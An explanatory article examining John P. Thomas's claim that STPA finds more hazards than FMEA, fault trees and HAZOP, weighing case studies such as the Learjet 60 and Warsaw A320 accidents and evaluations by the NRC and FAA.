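# John P. Thomas on STPA compared with FMEA, fault tree analysis and HAZOP

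## How the methods work, and why Thomas says the older ones miss hazards

Hazard analysis is a structured search for hazards and their causes, so that engineers can remove or control them. A hazard is a system state that, under worst-case surrounding conditions, leads to a loss. Examples are a chemical reactor above its safe pressure and an aircraft running out of runway with no means of slowing down. Engineers still do much of this work with three methods from the 1940s to the 1960s: Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis, and the Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP). System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and its developers say it finds what the other three find and much more.

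John P. Thomas is an MIT researcher who has directed the university's Engineering Systems Lab. He and his MIT colleague Nancy Leveson wrote the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for applying the method to real systems.

### The three older methods

In an FMEA, the analyst starts by listing the components of a design, then records how each can fail (its failure modes), the mechanism behind each failure, and its effects, first nearby and then on the whole system. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Traditional Hazard Analysis*, a lecture that includes slides by Thomas, gives the example of a bridge crane's hoist motor. Defective bearings stop the motor, so the hoist cannot rise and the load stays suspended. The resulting worksheet can run to thousands of pages for a large system. FMEA is good at finding single points of failure in hardware, but the analyst considers failures one at a time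 and needs a detailed design and parts with known failure modes.

Fault tree analysis, which Bell Labs developed in 1961 for the Minuteman missile, works in the opposite direction. The analyst picks an unwanted "top event", works out what could cause it, and joins the causes with AND and OR gates until the branches end in basic events. The analyst then reads off the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. If the top event needs A together with either B or C, the minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. A fault tree therefore captures combinations that an FMEA leaves out, and the analyst doesn't spend time on failures that don't contribute to the top event.

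The British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the early 1960s. It starts from the intended operation of a plant. A mixed team under a leader applies the guide words "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" to each variable of interest, such as flow or pressure. For "no flow", the team discusses whether it could happen, how, how the operators would find out, and whether the result would be dangerous. The team records the deviations, their causes and consequences, and the actions to take. According to the MIT lecture, HAZOP uncovers complex accidents by simple means, but its results depend heavily on the engineers' judgement, and it reduces human behaviour to following a procedure or departing from it.

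### The four steps of STPA

STPA is based on an accident model that Leveson named STAMP, in which accidents come from inadequate control and not only from failures. The model's basic unit is a feedback loop, in which a controller issues commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller may be a pilot, a piece of software or a manager. It acts on a "process model", a representation of the state the process is in, which may be a person's mental picture or a set of values stored in software. When the process model doesn't match the real state, a command that looks sensible can be disastrous. STAMP still includes component failures as one cause of inadequate control.

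The analysis has four steps, which Thomas (2020), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, sets out for flight-test engineers:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their commands, their feedback and the processes they control. People, software and organisations all appear in the same diagram.
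3. They go through every command in the diagram and look for unsafe control actions. A command can create a hazard by being absent when safety requires it, by being present when it should not be, by coming too early, too late or out of order, or by stopping too soon or lasting too long.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a correct command could fail to take effect.

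For the third step, Thomas requires each unsafe control action to name a controller, a type, a command and a context, in that order, as in "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd when vehicle is moving". The context makes the command unsafe, since shifting to park is harmless in a stationary car. Negating the sentence gives a requirement that the computer shall not provide that command while the vehicle is moving. For the fourth step, he provides a diagram of the control loop marked with possible problems, including a flawed algorithm, a wrong process model, late or missing feedback, a failed sensor and a conflicting command from another controller.

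### One accident, three analyses

Thomas uses the crash of a Learjet 60 business jet at Columbia, South Carolina, on 19 September 2008 as a teaching example. Both pilots and two passengers died. Severely underinflated tyres burst during the take-off run and threw debris into the wheel wells. AeroSafety World (2010) reports that the debris damaged electronic sensors and hydraulic lines there. The captain rejected the take-off after the aircraft had passed V1, the speed beyond which a crew should normally continue. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a "squat switch" circuit, which registers whether the aircraft is on the ground, had gone to its "air" setting, probably because the tyre failure had damaged the wiring. Without the ground signal, the control system stowed the thrust reversers, the devices that turn engine thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing.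 While the captain was still commanding reverse, the engines pushed the aircraft forward at close to take-off power.

Thomas writes on his slide about the accident that the control system "operated exactly as designed". That is true of the control logic but of little else on the aircraft. The accident began with burst tyres and damaged wiring, so it is not a pure "no failure" case. According to AIN's trade-press account, *NTSB* (2010), the board gave the probable causes as the underinflated tyres and the decision to stop after V1. However, the NTSB's final report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff, Global Exec Aviation, Bombardier Learjet 60, N999LJ* (2010), lists design deficiencies in the thrust reverser system among the safety issues.

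An FMEA of such an aircraft would have a row for the squat switch. The failure mode would be an "air" signal on the ground, caused by broken wiring. The local effect would be that the control logic treats the aircraft as airborne, and the system effect would be that the reversers stow. An analyst could write this row, and it would capture part of the accident. But the analyst might well record "reversers stowed" as the safe outcome, because designers lock reversers in flight to prevent crashes. In 1991 one opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people aboard died. The row also treats the switch in isolation, with intact tyres and no pilot demanding full reverse.

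In a fault tree, the top event could be "forward thrust on the ground while the crew commands reverse". An AND gate below it would join a high power setting to a false "air" signal. An OR gate below that signal would join its possible causes, including tyre debris in the wiring. This tree describes the accident well, but somebody has to choose that top event. A tree built from a more obvious choice, "reversers do not deploy", would lead to the damaged switch without including the forward thrust.

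For STPA the loss is death or injury, and the hazard is an aircraft that does not slow down when the crew needs to stop. The control structure puts the crew above the control logic, and the control logic above the engines and reversers, with the squat switches supplying feedback. The third step then yields entries of this sort:

| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Command absent | Control logic does not deploy the reversers when the aircraft is on the ground and the crew commands reverse |
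| Command present | Control logic provides forward thrust when the aircraft is on the ground and the crew commands reverse |
| Wrong time | Control logic deploys the reversers seconds after touchdown on a short or wet runway |
| Wrong duration | Control logic stops holding the reversers open while the aircraft is still rolling fast |

In one loss scenario for the forward-thrust entry, debris could cut the wiring and cause false feedback, leaving the process model at "in air". In another, the crew may add power because they believe the reversers are deployed. The *Handbook* recounts that the crew of a Tupolev airliner made this mistake in Moscow in 2012, after a soft crosswind landing had not triggered the weight switches, and drove the aircraft into a highway embankment.

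All three analyses look better in hindsight, but they differ in how the analyst comes to consider the forward thrust. In STPA, the analyst reaches it by working through the list, whereas the other two depend on someone having already thought of it.

A landing at Warsaw in 1993 fits Thomas's thesis better. The Airbus A320's software allowed the reversers to open only with at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and the wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down in a crosswind, one side first, and its wheels hydroplaned on the wet runway. Thomas (2018) writes in *A new approach to software safety using STPA* that the reversers opened nine seconds after touchdown, too late to keep the aircraft on the runway, and that two people died. The MIT lecture uses a simplified version of the system as an exercise. The reversers open if at least two of three weight sensors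 and two of three speed sensors indicate a landing, and students draw the fault tree for reversers that do not operate. Apart from failures of the computer or the reversers, the tree has six minimal cut sets, each consisting of the failure of two weight sensors or two speed sensors. None of these occurred at Warsaw, where no part had failed. The sensors correctly indicated that the aircraft did not meet the software's conditions for having landed, but those conditions were wrong. Airbus afterwards lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

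### The argument and its strong form

The theory behind these examples is mostly Leveson's, and Thomas has built on it since his MIT dissertation, where Thomas, in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, names flawed requirements among the causes that fault tree analysis overlooks. As premises and conclusion it goes roughly like this:

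1. Every hazard analysis rests on some model of how accidents happen. FMEA and fault trees rest on a chain of failures, each leading directly to the next. HAZOP adds deviations from intended operation.
2. Software does not wear out or break at random. It does what people specified, and when it contributes to an accident the mistake usually lies in the specification.
3. Parts that all meet their requirements can still combine dangerously. The Mars Polar Lander was lost in this way: its legs gave off a brief false signal as they unfolded, and the software, as required, took the signal for touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres up.
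4. Accidents of this kind therefore offer no failure for an analyst to start from or to arrive at, and methods that search for failures pass them by.

The *Handbook* accepts that the older approach works, provided that parts operate independently and behave the same in isolation as in the whole, there are no feedback loops, and analysts can study interactions two at a time. Electromechanical systems came close enough to meeting these conditions. Leveson thinks software-intensive systems do not, and neither do operators who supervise automation and make mistakes because they are confused about its state.

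Some premises are weaker than others. In *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop* (2015), Thomas told an audience at the physics laboratory CERN that "Software always operates as designed", which is too strong, because programmers make coding errors. Leveson is more careful in the first chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), where she allows for such errors and argues only that inadequate requirements are much more likely to be the cause. The first premise fits HAZOP badly, because a deviation doesn't require a broken part. Applying the guide word "reverse" to the direction of thrust is almost enough to identify the Learjet event.

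The developers conclude from this theory that the causes STPA identifies are, as Leveson writes in the *Primer*, "a superset of those identified by other techniques". Five years later, her introduction to the *Handbook* reported that in every one of many evaluations, STPA "found all the causal scenarios found by the more traditional analyses" and many more. The same passage mentions blind tests in which only STPA found the cause of an accident. It cites no individual studies and refers the reader to workshop presentations. In 2026, Leveson repeated in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that STPA scenarios include "not only the failure and deviation scenarios" of the traditional methods but also design flaws, software flaws and poor management decisions. She added that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist, and that the published ones often suffer from inexperienced STPA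 teams and very simple applications.

Claiming that STPA finds a "superset" of the causes is stronger than claiming that it finds additional ones, because it means STPA misses nothing the other methods catch. The theory can show that STAMP can account for component failures, but not that a given team, working down from commands, will write down every worn seal and cracked relay that an FMEA team would list by going through the parts one by one. Only comparisons of finished analyses can settle that, and a single cause that an FMEA found and STPA missed would refute the claim in its strict form.

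### The wheel brake comparison

In one such comparison, published in 2014, Leveson, Wilkinson, Fleming, Thomas and Tracy compared STPA with ARP 4761, the aerospace industry's guidance for safety assessment. An ARP 4761 assessment opens with a functional hazard assessment (FHA), in which analysts list the ways each aircraft function can fail and rate the severity of each failure. Fault trees and FMEAs come later, as a diagram in the NASA paper *A Call for Functional Hazard Assessment* shows. The five researchers applied STPA to an aircraft wheel brake system that ARP 4761 uses as a worked example.

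They concluded that STPA identifies hazards that the ARP 4761 process omits, "particularly those associated with software, human factors and operations". They called STPA "one possibility" rather than the only remedy. Fabre (2014) passed their conclusion on in full to a mailing list of safety engineers in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) presented the same example at a British conference in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, and judged that the standard's process had limited effectiveness for modern software-intensive aircraft.

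The test was not blind, since people with a stake in STPA did the new analysis when the standard's own analysis was already in print. There was also no hidden flaw for either side to find. The standard's worked example was a weak basis for comparison. Squair (2014), a safety engineer replying in the same thread, pointed out that other researchers had found problems in it as early as 1999, and he doubted that it served the standard well. The result therefore concerns a textbook example and may not apply to a competent aircraft manufacturer's analyses. Squair agreed with the MIT group on the main point. The standard's text defines the aim of an FHA as identifying each "failure condition", so the focus on failure comes from the standard's instructions and not from a poor example.

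### What a fault tree can hold

An analyst can write any statement in a fault tree box, including "software requires 6.3 tons on each strut and the aircraft lands on one wheel" as easily as "sensor fails". If that is right, the older methods can represent the causes that Thomas says they miss, and STPA's advantage is the questions it leads people to ask.

Some of Thomas's own teaching examples involve missed causes that a fault tree could have included. The MIT lecture shows part of a real fault tree for TCAS, an airborne collision-avoidance system, and notes that it omits the case where the conflict alert appears but the controller never notices it. That event would fit easily into the tree. His CERN lecture describes the explosion of a tank with two relief valves. The operator's indicator lights showed the primary valve open, but they were only detecting that power had reached it. The analysts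 had calculated a low probability that both valves would fail together and had ignored the chance of a design error in the wiring, for which they had no probability. They could have included that error too if they had been willing to add an event without a probability.

Ladkin (2014), a professor at Bielefeld who joined the thread on the wheel brake report, had tried this. His group took the pressure vessel from the standard *Fault Tree Handbook*, an example that several authors including Leveson had reworked, analysed the causes in its control loops, and converted the result mechanically into a fault tree. He calls that tree obviously "more complete" than the earlier ones. A fault tree could therefore hold the results of an analysis of control, which is what STPA supplies. Ladkin agrees with the MIT group that FMEA and fault trees, as industry performs them, miss hazards that matter, and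 he lists real cases, including the uncommanded pitch movements of a Malaysian Boeing 777 out of Perth in 2005. But he thinks engineers could do much better by adding completeness checks to the methods they already have, without learning a whole new model of accidents. He also recalls that in 2010 the computer scientist Daniel Jackson reworked an example from Leveson's book in the modelling language Alloy and found things that STPA had not. STPA was evidently not exhaustive on that example, but Alloy is not one of the traditional methods, so the result does not contradict the superset claim.

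The objection has limits, because a fault tree handles delays, gradual changes and transitions between phases of operation poorly, according to the MIT lecture, and the nine seconds at Warsaw were a delay. In 2022 Mutuel described how a team at the helicopter maker Bell, part of Textron, had used STPA alongside the standard civil and military processes while developing a future rotorcraft with advanced autonomy. According to the summary by Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, the team meant to add its STPA findings to the existing analyses but could not add all of them. Some complex unsafe behaviours did not fit into processes such as the FHA, even once the team knew about them, because those processes accept only rigid types of cause.

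That is weak evidence of a gap in notation as well as in prompting, because the summary gives no example or count and Thomas is one of its two authors. It also singles out the FHA, which is much more rigid than a fault tree. An FHA has entries for functions that fail, and a function that works as intended but at the wrong moment does not obviously fit. This matters in aircraft certification because the later steps of ARP 4761 trace how failures could cause the hazards identified in the FHA. If a behaviour cannot be entered in the FHA, analysts may never draw a fault tree for it, even if a fault tree could have represented it.

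## Case comparisons by Thomas and his colleagues

Unlike the wheel brake example, most of Thomas's other comparisons are what he calls blind tests. Analysts apply STPA to a real control system that misbehaved in service after engineers had approved it, and they do not know what went wrong.

### A turbine that shut itself off

Some boiling water reactors have a high-pressure coolant injection system (HPCI), which pumps water into the reactor when the level falls too low. A steam turbine drives the pump. Steam reaches the turbine through three valves in a row: an admission valve that opens when the plant needs water, a trip valve that is normally open, and a governor valve that a digital flow controller uses to regulate the turbine.

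In a normal start the turbine is at rest and the governor valve is closed. The start signal begins to open the admission valve. Once that valve is 17% open, a limit switch sends the flow controller an "enable" signal, indicating a real demand for water, and the controller brings the pump up to its set flow. To protect the turbine against a leaking admission valve, the controller's software closes the governor valve if the turbine reaches 1,000 rpm with no enable signal.

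At one plant, this protection kept the system from working. Bruce Geddes, a control engineer, described the event to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advisory committee (*Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2013). The admission valve leaked, and steam was already turning the turbine at about 700 rpm when the operators began a routine test. At that speed, the software could not reset the governor valve, so it was wide open. The control room showed pump flow but not turbine speed, so nobody knew the turbine was turning. When the operators pressed the button, the already turning turbine passed 1,000 rpm before the admission valve was 17% open, and the controller shut off the steam. The operators tried two or three times, with the same result.

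Geddes told the committee that everything had behaved as designed. Dennis Bley, a committee member, replied, "Except for the steam admission valve." Thomas answered that the designers had known that valves leak, and that the surprise was the logic that turned a leak into a shutdown. Bley and Thomas are both right, since the valve was faulty but the design was supposed to cope with that fault.

For the blind test, Geddes gave a block diagram of the system to Thomas and Blandine Antoine, another MIT researcher. Three days later they returned a list of things that could make the system misbehave, and Geddes recognised one of them as the cause of the event. Thomas said he would have loved to know about the problem beforehand, "but Bruce wouldn't tell me", which suggests Thomas knew there was something to find.

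Thomas reproduces part of the list in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, a set of slides for the NRC from 2018, under the heading that STPA "identified the problem". The unsafe control action is an "increase governor valve position" command during an accident when the turbine is already turning too fast. The slides list 14 possible causes, all involving feedback. In three of them, an enable signal arrives late because the limit switch is misaligned or set too high, the admission valve opens too slowly, or the command to open it comes late. The other 11 include a premature enable signal, a corrupted flow reading and a failed sensor.

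The late enable signal on the slide matches the event in both the signal and the kind of fault. But the slide doesn't mention the leaking valve, the turbine already spinning or the race between the enable signal and the 1,000 rpm limit. The slide's command is also the opposite of the one in the event, where the controller closed the governor valve. Geddes told the committee that the analysis also covered closing the valve at the wrong time, so the slide may understate the analysis. Judging by the slide alone, STPA gave the engineers a good question to pursue, but they would still have had to work out the mechanism. Geddes already knew the answer when judging that the list contained it.

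### The study behind the turbine test

The test was part of a larger study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US electricity utilities. *Demonstration of Integrated Hazard Analysis for Digital Reactor Trip Systems* (Shorthill, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) cites the resulting 2013 report as a comparison of five methods: FMEA, fault tree analysis, HAZOP, STPA and purpose graph analysis. EPRI counted six because it tried FMEA in two versions, one starting from components and the other from functions. The team took two systems from its records of real plant events and applied each method to each system separately.

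Ray Torok, EPRI's project manager, introduced the study's principal investigators to the committee: Geddes, the risk analyst Dave Blanchard, and John Thomas, who had just finished a PhD at MIT on hazard analysis. The study is therefore not independent of STPA's developers, although EPRI ran it and the other two investigators came from the nuclear industry.

The turbine example didn't test the other methods as fully as it tested STPA. Geddes said that neither a component FMEA nor a fault tree would reveal the event. But Blanchard explained that the fault tree in this example stopped at the governor valve, where the analyst could either continue into the digital controller with more fault trees or switch to another method. The example therefore doesn't show what a fault tree of the controller's own logic would have found.

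The older methods did better on the second system, the circulating water system of a plant that needs four running pumps to stay at full power. Technicians replacing a failed communication module dropped a screw, which shorted the circuit board that the modules shared and disabled a second module. Half of the control system lost contact with the other half. Valves that receive no signal close by default, so the plant lost pumps and tripped.

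Blanchard's fault tree had produced minimal cut sets with pairs of control components that could stop too many pumps. This surprised the team because the system had a lot of redundancy. A HAZOP, led by a trained facilitator from Rolls-Royce, then identified the shared circuit board as a single cause that could disable both modules. The component FMEA had missed the board, although the people who did it had about 30 years of experience. "We could have, we should have and we would have, but we didn't," Geddes said. The team already knew about the event and used HAZOP to see whether it would find it, so this was not a blind test.

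John Stetkar, another committee member, noticed that the FMEA assumed throughout that the standby controller would work. He blamed the analyst rather than the method. This defence of FMEA is reasonable in principle, but engineers rely on analyses as people actually do them, and someone could defend any method, including STPA, the same way.

The team concluded that analysts should blend methods. According to Geddes, a reasonable effort on each of two methods can cost less than pushing one to its limit. Torok suggested that a top-down analysis could show where a detailed FMEA was worth doing, and perhaps cut it from 1,000 pages to 100.

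*Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) reports a stronger conclusion, that no single method is adequate for digital hazards, and attributes it to EPRI-sponsored research. The EPRI reports it cites are from 2015 and 2016 and cover cyber security, so the conclusion may not come from the 2013 study. In that later work, STPA and fault trees both scored well, but neither could identify, evaluate and rank the hazards alone. STPA was good at finding failure modes specific to digital equipment, where fault trees struggled. These results don't fit well with the idea that an engineer who has done STPA can skip the other methods.

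### The cooling system

Thomas (2020), in *A Systems Approach to Safety using STAMP/STPA*, presented a comparison in which separate teams applied all four methods to one industrial cooling system. The slides do not name the plant, but one heading includes the term "stator cooling", which suggests a large electrical generator.

The original controller shut the process down if a single sensor showed low pressure, low flow or high temperature. One faulty sensor could cause a needless shutdown costing about $1 million. The owner spent about $1 million more on a new controller with three sensors for each quantity. The new software treats a sensor as faulty, and ignores it, when its signal goes outside the calibrated range. If all three sensors for a quantity look faulty, it shuts the process down.

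The three flow sensors can measure up to 60 gallons a minute. One pump normally runs while a second stands by, but every nine months maintenance staff run both together. The flow then exceeds the range of all three sensors, and the controller treats this as a loss of flow measurement. It shuts down the process even though there is more cooling than usual, no part has failed and everyone has followed procedure.

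| Method | Analysts | Person-hours | Found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Professional HAZOP practitioners | 120 | No |
| FMEA | Industry professionals with FMEA experience | Over 1,000 | No |
| Fault tree analysis | Specialists with decades of experience | Not available | No |
| STPA | Novices, trained by an STPA expert | 1 to 32 | Yes, all seven teams |

Thomas's excerpts, which he simplified for the slides, show how the professionals missed the problem. The FMEA considers the flow sensors one at a time. If one reads high, the other two outvote it, and the analysis goes no further. The fault tree estimates about one needless shutdown in 757 years, compared with one in 38 years for the old system. That estimate covered only broken sensors, so with a planned shutdown of this kind every nine months, it was too optimistic by a factor of about 1,000.

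The HAZOP came closest. One row lists "both pumps on simultaneously" as a cause of the deviation "higher flow", and this is the situation that triggers the shutdown. In the effect column, the team wrote that there was no meaningful effect because high flow is good. The guide words had led the team to the right situation, but the team judged it by its effect on the cooling, not by how the controller would interpret it.

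STPA analysts work through the same situation in the opposite direction, starting with an unsafe control action, "controller provides shutdown command when cooling is adequate". They ask what conclusion would lead the controller to issue that command. It might conclude that all three flow sensors are faulty. They then ask what readings would lead to that conclusion, and what could cause such readings in a healthy plant. The last question leads them to the two pumps. This is the clearest example in Thomas's work of a finding that depended on the questions asked, because the HAZOP team already had the decisive fact.

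The numbers are less certain. Thomas says that no team, whatever its method, knew about the flaw, and that the STPA teams received only a general description of the system as it was available before the incidents. But in some runs the STPA facilitator was only "partially blind". One slide counts seven STPA teams, and another says that the study "has been replicated 10 times" with the same result. Even if each team counts as an independent trial, seven successes out of seven are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 35%, and ten out of ten with up to 26%. These figures apply only to this one flaw.

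The hours are not directly comparable either. The FMEA ran to more than 200 pages and, Thomas notes, covered many more design details than the other analyses. An STPA team that finished in half an hour cannot have covered the same material. Thomas warns that he selected the STPA results "to show key differences between methods", that the comparison is a single data point, and that nobody should take 32 hours as a recommended limit.

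### Software that shuts down a stuck engine

If a jet engine stays at high thrust after the pilot has pulled the lever back, it can push the aircraft off the runway. Thrust control malfunction software guards against this by shutting the engine down, but it must not do so in the air. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, by Van Houdt and Thomas, describes how staff from aviation authorities learned STPA in a short class and then applied it to already certified systems, including this software. According to Van Houdt and Thomas, the participants did not know about the relevant service events until they had finished.

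One of the unsafe control actions is "TCM provides shutdown cmd when aircraft is in flight", where TCM is the software. The hazard is too little thrust to stay airborne. To reach a loss scenario, the analysts work out what would lead the software to send this command. It would have to register the aircraft as on the ground and the engine as stuck at high thrust. It would determine the latter from two inputs, a high actual thrust and a low commanded thrust.

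The analysts then ask how those inputs could arise with nothing broken. An engine needs time to slow down, so a pilot who pulls the lever back abruptly will briefly produce this combination in a healthy engine. If the software also has the wrong status for whether the aircraft is on the ground, all its conditions for shutting the engine down are met. Pilots usually move both levers together, so both engines could stop at once.

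The slides list three catastrophic flaws in certified systems. One fits this pattern because it involves no failure. Three systems interact in a way that shuts down both engines if the thrust levers move faster than usual in certain conditions. Another flaw requires two failures whose combined effect is counter-intuitive, and the third requires only a single failure that affects several software systems. FMEA is designed to trace single failures, so if the certification analyses missed the third flaw, the explanation can't be that older methods only cover broken parts.

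Thomas compares the STPA findings with two events. In 2016 the software caused both engines of an aircraft to flame out, and the only consequence was a delay. In 2018 the same thing happened to another aircraft, which landed but got stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Maintenance staff found no failed component, and an investigation later traced the problem to the software. According to the slides, the flaws in both events exactly matched the STPA findings.

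Outsiders cannot check that match, because the slides omit the names of the aircraft and the investigation and include no comparison of the findings with the event reports. According to the slides, the design in the 2018 case violated regulation and the flaws were overlooked. This suggests a lapse in applying existing rules as well as a weakness in the methods.

### Scores and samples

Johnson's 2017 drone study reports percentages, while the other cases each report a single hit or miss. Johnson compared an existing FHA with STPA results on unsafe coordination, the ways several controllers can fail to work together. The FHA did not cover five of the nine categories of unsafe coordination, and it missed 55% of the scenarios in the other four.

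The answer key was the list of scenarios found by STPA, which favors STPA in the scoring. Any scenario that the FHA found and STPA missed is not on the list, so it cannot count for the FHA or against STPA. Suppose that STPA finds 100 scenarios and an FHA finds 45 of them plus 20 others. STPA scores 100% and the FHA 45% against the STPA list, but 83% and 54% against all 120 scenarios. STPA still scores higher, but the 20 scenarios it missed would contradict the claim that its results are a superset of the FHA's. A fairer key would merge both lists and have outside engineers remove the scenarios that could not happen. Johnson's figures do show that the FHA missed a great deal, if the STPA scenarios are realistic.

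The blind tests have a related problem in how the systems were chosen. The turbine, the cooling system and the thrust software each had a flaw that had survived the original engineering process. If an older method had caught the flaw in time, engineers would have fixed it and there would have been no incident to build a test around. The original analyses therefore score zero in this sample, however good they are in general. STPA's successes are still some evidence in its favor, since it could have failed these tests. But the sample can't include flaws that an FMEA caught and STPA would have missed, because engineers repaired them before the system went into service.

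These cases therefore show that experienced teams using standard methods have missed dangerous flaws in systems that then went into operation. They cannot show how often that happens, or how often STPA would do better. To measure this, researchers would have to pick systems before anyone knew of a flaw and follow them in service, or plant several kinds of flaws, including worn parts as well as bad logic, and see which teams found which.

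Nearly all of these accounts omit false alarms. A long enough list of possible causes will contain the true one, and Thomas's turbine slide lists 14 for a single command. Judging that list would require knowing how many of the causes were realistic and how long an engineer would need to check them all. The same complaint applies to traditional methods. Bley told the NRC committee that he had been through piles of FMEAs and had "yet to see anything especially useful" in them. The committee's consultant, Myron Hecht, replied that an FMEA with no surprises is reassuring.

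Working time is almost as hard to compare, because only the cooling study reports hours. From these, Thomas calculates a cost of $2,400 for STPA (32 hours at $75 an hour) and a return of 416 times the investment. The cost leaves out training, which took up to 30 hours, and the return assumes that there is a million-dollar flaw to find.

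## Evaluations with nuclear and aviation regulators

Regulators are useful judges of a hazard analysis method because they review other people's designs and have no product to defend. The NRC and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) each sponsored a study in which staff learned STPA and then tried it on systems with flaws that only the organisers knew about. Thomas wrote up the NRC study and co-wrote the report on the FAA study.

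### Two weeks at the NRC

In August 2021 the NRC held a week of STPA seminars and then a week of workshops. Thomas (2021) reports in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* that 59 staff members attended and 54 answered surveys. They ranged from summer hires to people with more than 20 years of experience. Some were specialists in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates accident frequencies from the estimated failure rates of parts and people.

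The NRC mainly wanted to know whether its staff could learn STPA well enough to review analyses that companies submit. For the workshops, the organisers assigned people at random to groups of two to eight and described two real systems to them. Nobody told the groups that professional teams using standard techniques had overlooked flaws in both systems, or that the flaws had led to incidents. An STPA expert was available to answer questions about the method. All the groups found real flaws, and those with about four or more members produced the most consistent results.

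The test was probably less blind than this suggests. In the seminar a week earlier, participants had analysed another real system on their own and then learned about actual events its designers had failed to anticipate. Anyone who remembered that exercise would have expected the next system to have a hidden flaw too. They still had to find it, but people look harder when they expect a flaw than they do in a routine review.

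Outsiders also have little to check. Thomas does not list the flaws, count the groups' other findings or name an independent judge, and the NRC restricts the session materials to participants. Thomas writes that both systems the groups analysed came from the nuclear industry, but *Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a Nuclear Facility* (Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues, 2024) describes the workshop as "non-nuclear group exercises". Gutierrez was the NRC's representative on the project.

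Survey responses were very favourable. All respondents agreed that STPA would produce insights into nuclear systems that current processes don't, though a few doubted that they could perform it successfully even with guidance and a facilitator. Some of the best performers were PRA specialists, although the *Handbook* warns that people with long experience of traditional methods may find STPA hardest to learn.

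### What the NRC staff were unsure about

NRC participants wrote part of the study themselves, and it is more cautious than the survey. They were thinking of a company that wants a licence for a safety system without design diversity. Design diversity means having two differently designed systems perform the same function, so that one design error doesn't disable both. The company would argue that it doesn't need a second design because STPA has already identified all the significant hazards. Before accepting that argument, the staff wanted to know:

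- how far the results depend on the analysts' competence, and how to judge that competence, including at suppliers
- how to review an STPA, since the NRC had no guidance for its reviewers or for applicants
- whether the requirements that go into the analysis are clear enough to test against
- whether the analysis would catch hazards that detailed design and coding introduce later
- what other evidence they would need, since they thought current verification practice would be inadequate without diversity

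A panel at an NRC conference in March 2022 discussed whether hazard analysis could be as effective as design diversity. The audience voted yes by 54% to 46%, according to the transcript, NRC's *Hazard Analysis for Nuclear Automation* (2022). Alan Wassyng, a software safety professor at McMaster University, was the only panellist to answer with an outright no. He praised STPA for revealing interactions with a system's surroundings, but knew of no experimental evidence that it makes diversity unnecessary. Thomas answered yes, then agreed with Wassyng that engineers need both hazard analysis and diversity. He described a nuclear plant where two suppliers had independently built modules on the same wrong assumption, so the diverse design gave no protection. He said STPA teams who had not been told about the problem later found it.

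NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, had already used STPA on its reactor protection system. Its engineer Paul Butchart told the NRC session that the company had checked the resulting safety constraints against its existing requirements. At the functional specification stage, 82 constraints matched no requirement. The number fell to 20 in detailed design and 15 in the final design. Those 15 concerned operators, so NuScale put them into its procedures. Thomas said that NuScale had submitted this work to the NRC as part of its safety assessment and that the NRC had approved it. Engineers would have filled some of the 82 gaps as the design matured even without STPA.

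In 2023 the NRC followed up with a case study of a digital reactor protection system, based on documents from a withdrawn reactor design. One team analysed the system with a facilitator in weekly meetings over five months, while a second team learned STPA at its own pace and observed. Gutierrez and colleagues report that group work was more effective than individual work and that short, intensive sessions would have been better than weekly meetings.

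Their main difficulty was that the documentation, though long, didn't explain what the operators were supposed to do and why. One analyst, trying to work out how long an operator should keep a protective function bypassed, could write only that there was "presumably" a point at which the operator makes certain checks. Real licence applications would have the same gap, because companies don't currently provide this material early in a review. The NRC staff had not yet worked out what information they would require. The case study didn't compare STPA with older methods, so it is evidence about the effort needed to review an STPA, not about how much STPA finds.

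### The aviation evaluation

The FAA's report is dated July 2024, and the agency reissued it in May 2025 with a small correction to the report's documentation page. Thomas and Van Houdt describe a project with about 20 experts from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts EASA and ANAC, the UN aviation body ICAO, and NASA. More than 80% of the experts had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

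The participants first discussed weaknesses in current regulation and wrote the questions they would use to judge STPA. After some training, they analysed certified systems, including the thrust control software, in workshops and individual projects. They then compared their results with data that a separate team had collected on what had gone wrong in service.

At the end they answered their own questions. The slides by Van Houdt and Thomas report that 94% said STPA addresses important gaps in current approaches. All of them said it is a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about software and about people. Opinion was less uniform on other questions:

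| Question | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would STPA catch the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice? | 69% | 6% | 25% |
| Does STPA offer a capability beyond current practice for technologies such as autonomy and electric vertical take-off aircraft? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| Should STPA be part of safety assessment? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| Will it be? | 75% | 12% | 13% |

These percentages suggest about 16 respondents, although neither the slides nor the report gives the number. With 16, the answers on the 737 MAX would be eleven yes, one no and four blank, and no other total up to 20 fits the percentages. One person changing their answer would then shift a result by about six percentage points.

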